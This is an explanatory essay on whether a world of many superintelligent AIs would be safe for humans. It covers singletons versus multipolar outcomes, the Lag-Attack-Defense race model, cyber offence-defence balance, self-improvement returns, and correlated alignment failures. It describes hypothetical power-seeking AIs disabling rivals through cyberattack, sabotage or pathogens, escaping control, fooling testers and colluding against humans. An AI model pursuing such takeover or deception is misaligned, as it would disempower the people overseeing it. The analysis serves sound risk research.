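# Would a world with many superintelligent AIs be safe for humans?

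## The claim and the steps it depends on

In writing about advanced AI, a multipolar outcome is a world in which several AI systems, or the groups that run them, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Some people hope that such a world would be safe for humans because the AIs would stop any one of them from dominating, much as rival states check one another. They also hope that humanity, though weaker than any of the AIs, would keep a say as one party among many. Others think that many superintelligent AIs would treat humans no better than a single one would.

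People have argued about this for some twenty years. Part of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can check yet, and a good part comes from people using "multipolar" and "safe" to mean different things.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. It could out-argue the best lawyers, out-plan the best generals, and do the same in almost any other field, whereas even the strongest chess program is good at only one game. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals vary independently, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A very capable system could therefore have almost any goal, and its intelligence alone is no reason to expect it to be kind.

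That is why alignment matters. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list. An aligned AI reliably acts on the intentions or interests of the people it serves, so it looks for ways to treat patients sooner. An unaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, and might shorten the list by deleting names.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last weeks if one laboratory's system rewrites its own software and gets better at rewriting it each time, or a decade if a dozen companies release slightly better systems every few months. Many people have assumed that the speed of takeoff determines how many AIs end up with power. The EA Forum post *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar world* describes a typical change of mind. Its author believed for years in a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar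 world", then partly came to expect a slow takeoff with many AIs, and worried more about races to the bottom as a result.

In a unipolar outcome, one AI or one group holds decisive power. For example, one laboratory's system might get a few months ahead, break into every rival's computers and shut their projects down. In a multipolar outcome, an American company, the Chinese state and a European consortium might each run a superintelligence, and an attack by any of them on another would fail. The terms come from international relations. According to the EA Forum entry on polarity, scholars in that field distinguish one, two, or more than two centres of power, though some use "multipolar" for anything above one. Writers on AI mostly follow the looser usage. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

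A unipolar world is also called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would count, and so would a democratic world republic whose citizens disagree about everything else. Bostrom even counts a single moral code, if enough agents adopt it and enforce it on the rest. A thousand AIs that bound themselves to one enforceable agreement could therefore be a singleton too, so the number of AIs does not determine whether a world is multipolar.

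### Where the idea came from

Bostrom's 2005 note contains early versions of both sides of the argument. A singleton could stop arms races, prevent one group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, and steer evolution away from outcomes nobody wants. But if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, because "all the eggs are in one basket." In a world of many states, the damage is limited when one fails, because its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run societies. People who hope that having many AIs would be safer apply the same reasoning to machines. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually.

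The economist Robin Hanson has long held the opposite view, that multipolar outcomes are more likely. *Superintelligence 17*, a January 2015 reading-group guide to the start of Bostrom's chapter 11, calls him "perhaps the loudest proponent" of this view. Hanson's standard scenario starts with "ems", software emulations of human brains. Ems have roughly human ability at first and can be copied by computer, so the world fills with competing minds well before anyone builds a superintelligence from scratch. This forecast does not imply that the outcome would be good. Bostrom's 2005 note cites an earlier model of Hanson's in which rival colonisers, with no singleton to restrain them, race into space and use up its resources.

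Bostrom's 2014 chapter "Multipolar scenarios" begins with an economic problem. He titled this part "Of horses and men", after the working horses that engines replaced. *Superintelligence 17* summarises the argument as assuming cheap machine substitutes for human workers, a rapid introduction, little regulation and strong property rights. Human wages then fall to around the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Capital, which includes the AIs, earns all of the income. People who own capital become very rich, and everybody else relies on charity or redistribution. If new minds also draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the pool runs short. This happens far faster with programs than with people, because programs can be copied quickly.

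No AI attacks anyone in that story. The property rights hold, which is a generous assumption, and many humans may still end up destitute.

A fuller defence of the multipolar world came a decade later from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology. Duettmann (2025), in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, treats polarity as a spectrum. At one end, a single global authority runs one superintelligence and keeps order through surveillance. At the other, AI agents, humans and hybrids of the two cooperate under shared protocols and norms. A world where a few governments each run a national AI project would fall somewhere between. Duettmann's view differed from most scenarios of the time in which near-human-level AI arrived within a few years. Those scenarios were unipolar, with either governments absorbing the laboratories or one AI escaping control.

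Duettmann concedes that in a world with many AIs, many actors could get hold of engineered pathogens and powerful cyberattacks, and any of the AIs might try to take over at any time. Societies can also fall into what Duettmann calls multipolar traps, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. But Duettmann also sees dangers in one organisation having sole control. It could lock in its values permanently or stagnate, and the fight for its top job would favour ruthless people. It would offer attackers a single target. It would probably test its AI less thoroughly than an ecosystem of rivals would, making it easier for a deceptive AI to fool. The prospect of its takeover might also provoke rivals with weapons of mass destruction to strike first. Duettmann concludes only that the multipolar world might "turn out to be the lesser evil" and that people should study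 it more.

Duettmann also offers three starting points for a good version. In "Comprehensive AI Services", many specialised systems would each perform a task, with some building further systems, so nobody would need to create a single general superintelligence. Cooperative AI is research on making AIs good at cooperating while guarding against collusion and deception. "Gaming the Future" would extend to AIs the rights, contracts and computer security that already let humans deal with strangers. Some of the proposed components exist. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, gives each part of a system only the permissions it needs, has a mathematical proof of its isolation properties, and withstood a test by the American defence research agency DARPA. This is a real achievement in security engineering, but it is far from evidence that a society of superintelligences would respect the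 partitions humans built for it.

### Two worlds under one word

Ten governments might each run a superintelligence that does what its government tells it to do. Or ten superintelligences might answer to nobody and each pursue its own goal, such as proving theorems or collecting computing power. Both worlds are multipolar, but we can call the first human-directed and the second AI-directed.

In a human-directed world, people have largely solved alignment, at least in the limited sense that the AIs obey somebody. The remaining worries are mostly old political ones on a larger scale, such as whether the AIs' owners go to war and what happens to people who own no AI. In an AI-directed world, no AI works for humans. Humans depend on what the AIs happen to want from them, or on rivalry between the AIs leaving them some room to act. Much of the dispute is about mixed cases, in which a few loyal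 systems exist among many independent ones.

Arguments for one of these worlds often do not carry over to the other. Most of Duettmann's complaints against a unipolar world are about people: officials who stagnate, leaders who become tyrants, and groups that impose their values on everybody. Spreading AI across many human groups would help with all of these problems if the AIs obey those groups, but it would help much less with AIs that obey no one. The point about testing is an exception, since many rival testers might catch a deceptive system that one organisation missed. "Gaming the Future" also considers AI systems that differ substantially from humans.

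### Three things "safe" could mean

The weakest meaning of "safe" is that humans survive. A stronger one is that they keep real influence over what happens. The strongest is that the future goes well.

Humans could have one of these without the others. They could survive on a reservation that the AIs maintain out of curiosity, with about as much influence over the world as gorillas have now. They could also lose their influence without being attacked, as AIs replace them in the economy, the state and culture, a process several writers call gradual disempowerment. And humans who kept their influence could still use it badly, for instance by spending most of the world's wealth on an arms race. Alignment would not fully solve this last problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could meet some of the coming challenges for us but not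 all, because some arrive before it does and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

A poll from June 2026 had both ambiguities. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, how much they agreed that "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". The statement is about how well the future goes, so someone who expects every human to survive could still agree with it completely. It also doesn't specify who is in charge of these worlds, which one respondent, Ozzie Gooen, called the big question.

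Another respondent, Paolo Bova, gave separate answers to the poll for two scenarios. If humans keep control, Bova wrote, most models of technology races show competition destroying most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases, because rivals cut corners on safety even when they would bear much of the harm themselves. If AIs are in control, faster optimisation could make this worse, while better means of coordination could make it milder, and Bova leaned towards worse. Dawn Drescher thought the poll's statement was too mild, arguing that competing AIs make vast suffering far more likely.

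The comments are more useful here than any count. The three authors work at CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* reports that the earlier round drew more than 60 comments across seven statements. The tallies in CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* come from the later round, which had no statement about multipolar worlds, and CaML warns that people who answer polls on the EA Forum may not be typical of alignment researchers. The poll therefore provides reasons from a self-selected group, but it doesn't measure what percentage of the field holds a given view.

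### The chain

With the terms fixed, the hope comes down to a chain of five steps:

1. Several AIs of comparable power last. If one of them pulls ahead and disables the others, the world is unipolar and everything rides on that one AI.
2. Some of the AIs side with humans, or else the rivalry among them happens to serve humans, perhaps because each wants human help against the others.
3. Humans have a say in what the AIs settle among themselves. An AI that is friendly to people but always loses the negotiation does not give them one.
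4. That say is worth enough. Winning a protected valley is a different result from winning a planet.
5. The say persists while the AIs go on improving and the economy needs people less and less.

Which steps matter most depends on who directs the AIs. If humans do, the second step is nearly true by definition for anyone who has an AI, and the doubt is instead about whether the balance lasts and whether people keep directing their own systems. If the AIs direct themselves, the claim depends mostly on the second and third steps. It also depends on what "safe" means, since people might not need any say merely to survive.

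Defenders of the claim offer three arguments for the steps that look weak. Trade might give AIs a reason to keep humans around even if none of them is on humans' side. Law might protect human property if AIs need property rules to deal with each other and find it awkward to exclude humans from those rules. Mild goodwill might be enough, because an AI that cared about humans only slightly could leave them a small share of a very large universe while giving up almost nothing.

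It is easy to overlook whether a balance among AIs would last, because a balanced world looks reassuring at any one moment. Schaeffer's notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) cover a talk by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, "Can goodness compete?", which distinguished two kinds of alignment tax, the disadvantage of having an AI that behaves well. First, such an AI may be slower or more expensive to build and run. Second, an AI that refuses to do certain things has fewer options than a rival that will do anything. Better engineering could reduce the first disadvantage. It is much harder to see how engineering would remove the second, and under steady competition even a small handicap can add up.

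All five steps holding is also less likely than any one of them holding. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵). This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out the possibility that trade, law or goodwill might keep humans safe even if a step failed. A 33% chance is alarming, but it would be much better than the alternative if that were a single AI with a 5% chance of being aligned.

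Among the defenders, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude in *The Polarity Problem* that many AIs would be safer than one because humans would be less likely to lose all their power. Duettmann argues that people have underestimated the dangers of a single controller. The technologist Ramez Naam also argues for having many AIs.

Among those who reject the hope, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would make deals with one another and leave humans out. Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs with conflicting goals would still ally against humans. Andrew Critch sees the danger in processes that don't depend on which agents carry them out. The pseudonymous blogger thenoviceoof, whose post appears in LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, thinks a war between AIs would be unlikely to save humans.

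Forecasters disagree about even the first step. When 51 of them had answered the Metaculus question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton*, their combined estimate was 50%, with a range from 21% to 85%.

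## Whether many AIs of similar power would last

Suppose the first AI able to disable its rivals appears in March and the second in May. Whether the world ends up with one dominant AI or two depends on how much the first can do in those two months and how long the second remains vulnerable after it appears. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of this race to accompany their tentative argument for many AIs over one.

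### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The simplest version has two AIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time is how long an AI needs, from first existing, to be acting on its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

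"Takeoff" has a slightly narrower meaning here than usual, because an AI could complete it without yet being superintelligent. An "attack" is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place.

Now count from the day the first AI's takeoff begins. The first AI can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The second is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. One AI prevails if the strike comes first:

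takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

The model gives the same result for a ten-day takeoff and a ten-year takeoff if the lag is the same, because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. This is surprising because many people have assumed that a slow takeoff means many AIs.

The two takeoffs cancel out only if they last equally long. If the second AI's takeoff lasts three months longer, that adds three months to the lag. One reason this might happen, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, is that an alignment tax could leave aligned systems slightly less capable than unaligned ones. Takeoff can also matter indirectly, because an AI that is already superintelligent when it gets loose would probably attack and defend faster than one that isn't.

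The paper works through two cases without giving a unit of time, so this report uses days. In the first case, the lag between the two AIs averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. Leaving out the shared takeoff, the first AI's attack is ready on day 6 and the second AI is not safe until day 63, a margin of 57 days. The paper treats each duration as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1 days, so the margin has a standard deviation of about 3.3 days. The chance that one AI prevails is therefore practically 1.

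In the second case, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence still takes 3. On average, the defence is ready on day 18, twelve days before the attack. If the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, the margin has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, and the chance that one AI prevails is about 0.003.

Both answers are extreme because the assumed spreads are narrow. If the lag and the attack time in the second case each had a standard deviation of 10 days, with the same averages, the chance of one AI prevailing would be about 20%. Nobody knows any of these durations to within three days, so the two cases are better read as examples of the arithmetic than as forecasts.

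The model favours the attacker. The second AI can survive only if the lag and the defence together take less time than the attack. One AI therefore prevails whenever the lag is longer than the attack, however quick the defence, and whenever defending takes longer than attacking, even with no lag. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, will get a high probability of a single winner. With one such set of guesses, the authors get at least 92%.

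Slowing the attack and the defence equally helps the defender if the lag before the defence starts stays the same. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The defence is ready after 101 days, so the attacker wins by a day. If scarce computing power makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the second AI is safe after 126 (the 51-day lag plus 75 days of defence).

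### What the model takes for granted

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make their largest assumption when they define "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a strategic AI that seeks power and will improve itself if it can. If the first AI capable of an attack does not seek power, or obeys a company that forbids attacks, a short attack time does no harm. But the same arithmetic would apply if a group of people ordered the attack.

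The authors then list eight further assumptions and relax four of them.

| Assumption | What it means | Relaxed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | The first AI can only attack and the second can only defend, unless they pursue other goals | Yes |
| Automatic behaviour | Each AI attacks or defends as soon as it can, whatever the odds | Yes |
| Known positions | Each AI knows whether it is ahead | Yes |
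| Two AIs | No third party exists | Yes |
| Certain outcomes | An attack works if, and only if, the target has no finished defence | No |
| One round | The AIs never meet again | No |
| Private decisions | Neither AI knows what the other has chosen | No |
| No bargaining | The AIs cannot avoid conflict by making a deal | No |

Once an AI's behaviour is no longer automatic, it attacks a rival only if it expects a better result than from leaving the rival alone. This happens when its chance of success is higher than (N − F) / (W − F), where W is the value it places on winning, F on a failed attack and N on leaving the rival alone. If winning is worth 100 to it, peace 20 and a failed attack 10, it will attack at any chance above 11%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, it needs a chance above 60%.

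Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a power-seeking AI to value winning far more than peace, and peace only somewhat more than failure. They conclude that such an AI will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as lost trade or a long war. The penalty looks like the most useful thing to work on, but it deters an attack only if the victim would survive and could tell who attacked.

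Letting the two AIs choose whether to attack or defend changes little. The second AI could attack too, but because it starts later, it succeeds only if its lag plus the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the time the first AI needs to prepare a defence. The first AI may also attack while the second is still preparing.

Hiding which AI is ahead has a larger effect. An AI might know that it and its rival are six months apart but be only 50% confident that it is ahead. If it attacks without a defence and turns out to be behind, it may lose everything, so it has a strong reason to defend itself first. Having more rivals strengthens that reason. An attacker with a 70% chance against each of four rivals has only a 24% chance of beating them all if the four contests are independent, which they would not be if all four rivals ran the same flawed software. The paper adds that encouraging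 more AGI projects might still be bad on balance, because it makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build AGI at all.

It is debatable whether uncertainty makes anyone cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that two countries might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. Whether uncertainty leads to caution or war depends on how the parties handle what they don't know. A well-calibrated AI that can't tell whether it is ahead should put its chances near 50%, but governments have often judged their chances less accurately.

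Ruling out bargains may seem the strangest assumption, since war is destructive and a deal could leave both sides better off. The authors defend it with James Fearon's 1995 argument that rational states fight because they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, and because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Whatever the weaker AI concedes, the stronger one still gains by attacking afterwards. This defense is persuasive if AIs can't make binding promises and much less so if they can. The authors accept that large gains from trade might also give the stronger AI a reason to keep its word.

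In all these versions, "multipolar" means only that a rival AI survived. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees have no power in the world, even though no single human or institution rules it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think their model is a poor fit for a conflict between AIs and humanity, which would look more like a conventional war.

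### The offence-defence balance

Whether many AIs of similar power would last depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how quick and easy attacking is compared with defending. High castle walls made defending easier, until cannon could break them. For AIs, most of the discussion is about computer security, because the most obvious way for an AI to disable a rival is to break into the rival's machines.

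Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that offence has the advantage when both sides invest little. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. The attacker finds one at random, and so does the defender, who fixes it. There is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. If both sides search until they find all 100 flaws and the defender fixes them in time, the attacker has nothing left to use. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described how the advantage shifts towards defence as both sides invest more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend that developers find and patch flaws in their own systems before any AI needs to defend itself, which would shorten defence time.

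*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that defenders would get that far, which is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. A browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but operators of power stations and other critical infrastructure may leave known flaws unpatched for years or even decades, and an attacker needs only one of them. An AI laboratory is probably somewhere in between, because it can patch its own code within hours but its data centres depend on a power grid that someone else runs.

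Greater intelligence might speed up attacks less than one would think. According to *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), many steps of an attack are already about as fast as they can be. Attackers automated network scanning long ago, connection speed limits how fast they can transfer stolen files, and phishing has to wait for a person to click. Defenders can also slow attacks, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms. But the chance of a breach is sensitive to the ratio between the two sides' speeds, and according to the paper, it is hard to predict whether AI will raise or lower that ratio.

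These arguments describe attackers who use known methods, but a superintelligence might find new ones. In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the balance in cybersecurity generally favours defence, the opposite of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's starting point. But Millidge suspects that an AI that had gone through rapid self-improvement would be very good at cyberattack. Both views leave open the crucial number, a superintelligence's attack time.

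Weapons other than software could also matter. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI might locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a leak-proof missile shield, either of which would remove the threat of retaliation. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes, even ones a superintelligence devised. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. In the model's terms, Fearon's countermeasures lengthen attack time and spying shortens the lag.

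*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and few arms are needed to deter it. As offence gets easier, their welfare falls and then rises again. A small shift towards defence could therefore make them worse off if offence dominates to begin with. This result may not carry over to AIs that can permanently disable one another.

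### Returns to self-improvement

The leader in an AI race may widen its lead if it can use its AI to build a better one, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. In a self-described highly speculative essay, Millidge argues that for one AI to win, the loop would have to be so fast that the AI could double its own capability in much less time than its lead over the next competitor.

A simple growth equation makes the argument clearer:

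rate of improvement = k × (capability)ʳ

Here k sets the overall speed, and r measures the returns: how much a more capable AI speeds up further progress.

If r is 1, returns are linear and capability grows exponentially. A leader three months ahead is always eight times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every six months.

If r is below 1, returns are sublinear and the follower catches up in relative terms. With r at 0.5 and a suitable k, a three-month lead makes the leader 56% more capable when the follower starts, but only 10% more capable four years later. Millidge describes sublinear growth as eventually levelling off. In this equation it only slows down, but a small lead still fades.

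If r is above 1, the lead grows explosively. If r is 2 and k is set so that the leader's capability approaches infinity after one year, a follower three months behind will by then be only four times as capable as when it started. Some physical limit would stop the leader's growth, but perhaps too late for the follower.

Millidge leans towards sublinear returns. Laboratories must double their resources each time they want to reduce a model's prediction error by the same amount. Better algorithms seem to improve efficiency by a roughly constant percentage each year, even though the field's workforce and funding have grown quickly. Millidge gives Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, as an example of a trend that did better.

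The evidence is thin, as Millidge admits. Prediction error doesn't directly measure ability, and a small reduction in error might make a large difference to what a model can do. Still, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that the case for an explosive rise in machine intelligence rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

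Training times are a stronger reason to expect many AIs of similar power to last. Training a successor often takes three to six months, so a laboratory with a six-month lead gets through one or two generations before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. New chips and power supplies take months or years more. Present models also produce at most a few thousand tokens, or word fragments, per second. This is far slower than the AI that earlier writers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined, which would think at roughly the clock speed of a processor and double its ability within seconds or hours.

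Even without a decisive attack on its rivals, a leading AI might keep growing faster than they do. Large human organisations lose much of their advantage to internal politics and poor communication, which copies of one AI might mostly avoid. Millidge replies that the others would notice and combine against the leader, as players do in strategy games like *Civilization*. The growth equation shows when this works. If capabilities add up, two rivals together can match a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of them, but it would take eight rivals to match a leader eight times as capable. Coalitions therefore protect the balance best where returns are already slow.

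### What would reverse the argument

This conclusion would be reversed most directly if AIs could improve quickly. Millidge concedes that the essay more or less imagines an AI improving an AI company, with the company's slow training runs, when an AI might instead improve itself. It could learn new skills as it works, or rewrite the software around its neural network, which takes far less time than retraining the network. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of such an intelligence explosion seriously, and cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half of the participants saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. A faster pace makes a month's lead worth more, though the survey did not cover whether one AI would win.

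The timing of the fast part of takeoff matters too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which the leader starts six months ahead. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover point, where its AI drives its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach crossover until month 15. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive advantage. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model this makes no difference, because a finished defence always works, even against a far more capable attacker. That assumption seems implausible for a gap as large as the one Bostrom describes. If a stronger attacker has a better chance of breaking a given defence, the shape of takeoff matters again, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge.

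Millidge's case would be weakest if cyberattacks were easy. The leading AI could enter the computers on which its rivals train their models and delete everything, or plant small faults that make the models worse without anyone noticing. This sabotage would also put rivals further behind, giving the leader more time for a final attack. Slower routes worry Millidge less. Gaining political influence or cornering the market for computing power would probably take longer than the few months that a close race allows. A pathogen aimed at a rival's staff might take weeks to months to prepare.

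One AI could also win later, in space. Millidge argues that a region of space would be hard to conquer once an AI had settled it, so an AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could end up with nearly everything, even if the others survived on Earth.

Strong security at every laboratory makes it harder for a hostile AI to eliminate its competitors, and just as hard for an aligned AI to eliminate hostile ones. People working on safety should therefore welcome this effect if they think a single AI probably wouldn't be aligned, but have reason to regret it if they think it probably would be.

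### How close the developers were in late 2026

Part of Millidge's argument depends on close rivals, and the leading laboratories were close rivals by late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. By mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI model had gained five points on its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, roughly two points above Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60.

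Other tests also show the leading models close together, but in a different order. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance.

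Positions also change quickly. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. It also reported that industry insiders doubted whether the company could catch up, but eleven weeks later Google was third.

The gap to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is harder to judge. The best of them are Chinese. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the October edition, the new Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, and its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

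Much of that apparent widening came from a change of test. Artificial Analysis notes that the open-weight gap was 3 points on the previous edition of the index. The new edition takes 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers, and includes harder science tasks, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro did particularly badly. Yet the same model beat every other on a test of work in a computer terminal, so how far behind the Chinese developers are depends a good deal on the task.

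Gaps in computing power may last longer than gaps in test scores. American export controls restrict which advanced AI chips Chinese developers can buy. A spy might copy a model's weights in a night, but the theft wouldn't give the spy's laboratory more computing power. If self-improvement requires many large experiments, a laboratory with little computing power would still have a slower takeoff.

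AI is also doing some of the research itself. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become so important in AI engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that this help doubled the efficiency of a laboratory's experiments every three months.

At that pace, a laboratory three months ahead would get twice as much out of its experiments as its rival. That would be a real advantage, but only in one part of the work, and final training runs would still take months. We also couldn't infer r, the returns to self-improvement, from such a trend, because each further advance may need more or harder experiments than the last. Other kinds of work have been harder to hand over to AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and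 none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

These figures suggest that the leading American developers are weeks or months apart and that Chinese developers are further behind, though by how much is less certain. They are good evidence against a lead of several years, but weaker evidence about the lag in the model, which is the time between the starts of two takeoffs. If takeoff began with one unexpected discovery, two laboratories with equal scores could still start a year apart. Outsiders also can't see everything the laboratories have. In June the highest-scoring model on the index, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable to users (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and a model that a company keeps entirely to itself would not appear in the ranking.

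None of these figures measures attack time. An index of coding and science scores doesn't measure how many days a superintelligence would need to disable another one for good, including its backups and its developer's ability to train it again. Even the Cyber Index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September is more relevant to defence, because it tests how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. The developers are so close that whether an attack succeeds could depend on how long it takes. With a lag of two months, a two-week attack succeeds however fast the defence is, while a year-long attack fails against any defence that is ready within ten months.

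## Whether variety among AIs makes up for imperfect alignment

Suppose the defences are ready in time and twenty AIs of similar power survive. Humans then need some of these AIs to be on their side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned and humanity loses. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive in the second case.

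The 10% is only an assumption. The argument also depends on whether one AI's failure makes the next one's more likely.

### Twenty gambles or one

If the twenty outcomes are independent, the chance that every AI is unaligned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That leaves an 88% chance of at least one aligned AI.

Now suppose that all twenty share one possible cause of failure. Every developer might, for example, reward its AI for answers that human raters find honest. This could produce AIs that are honest, or AIs that are good at seeming honest to people less clever than they are. Either all twenty AIs are aligned or none are, so the chance of at least one aligned AI is back to 10%, the same as with a single AI.

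Someone who is unsure whether the AIs share a cause or are independent can weight the figure for each case by its probability. With an 80% chance of a shared cause and a 20% chance of independence, the result is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 88%, or about 26%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the law of large numbers to get from a 10% chance for each AI to a tenth of the population, but that law doesn't apply when one cause determines the outcome for every AI, as with a million copies of one model.

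Safeguards on a single AI can also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or developers who won't make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, since nobody can yet test the techniques on a superintelligence.

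### How alike present models are

Correlated failure means that several AIs go wrong in the same way because they share methods, data or the earlier models they were built from. Present models share much of all three. Dung and Mai describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a default part of training at many developers.

AI models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through multiple-choice tests. On a set of 71 models from a Stanford leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.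 More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

The same study includes a simulation in which each of twenty firms picks a model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. With the real models, about 20% got none. Some of that difference is appropriate, because a poor applicant should rank low everywhere, but it shows that twenty rankings can be far from independent.

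Forecasts are a useful test of whether AIs make different mistakes, because nobody can look up the answers in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty forecasters as alike as these models are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, compared with between three and seven for twenty humans.

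This kind of similarity is hard to notice from outside. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when several AIs check a piece of work and all approve it, the result looks the same whether the work is sound or they all missed the same flaw.

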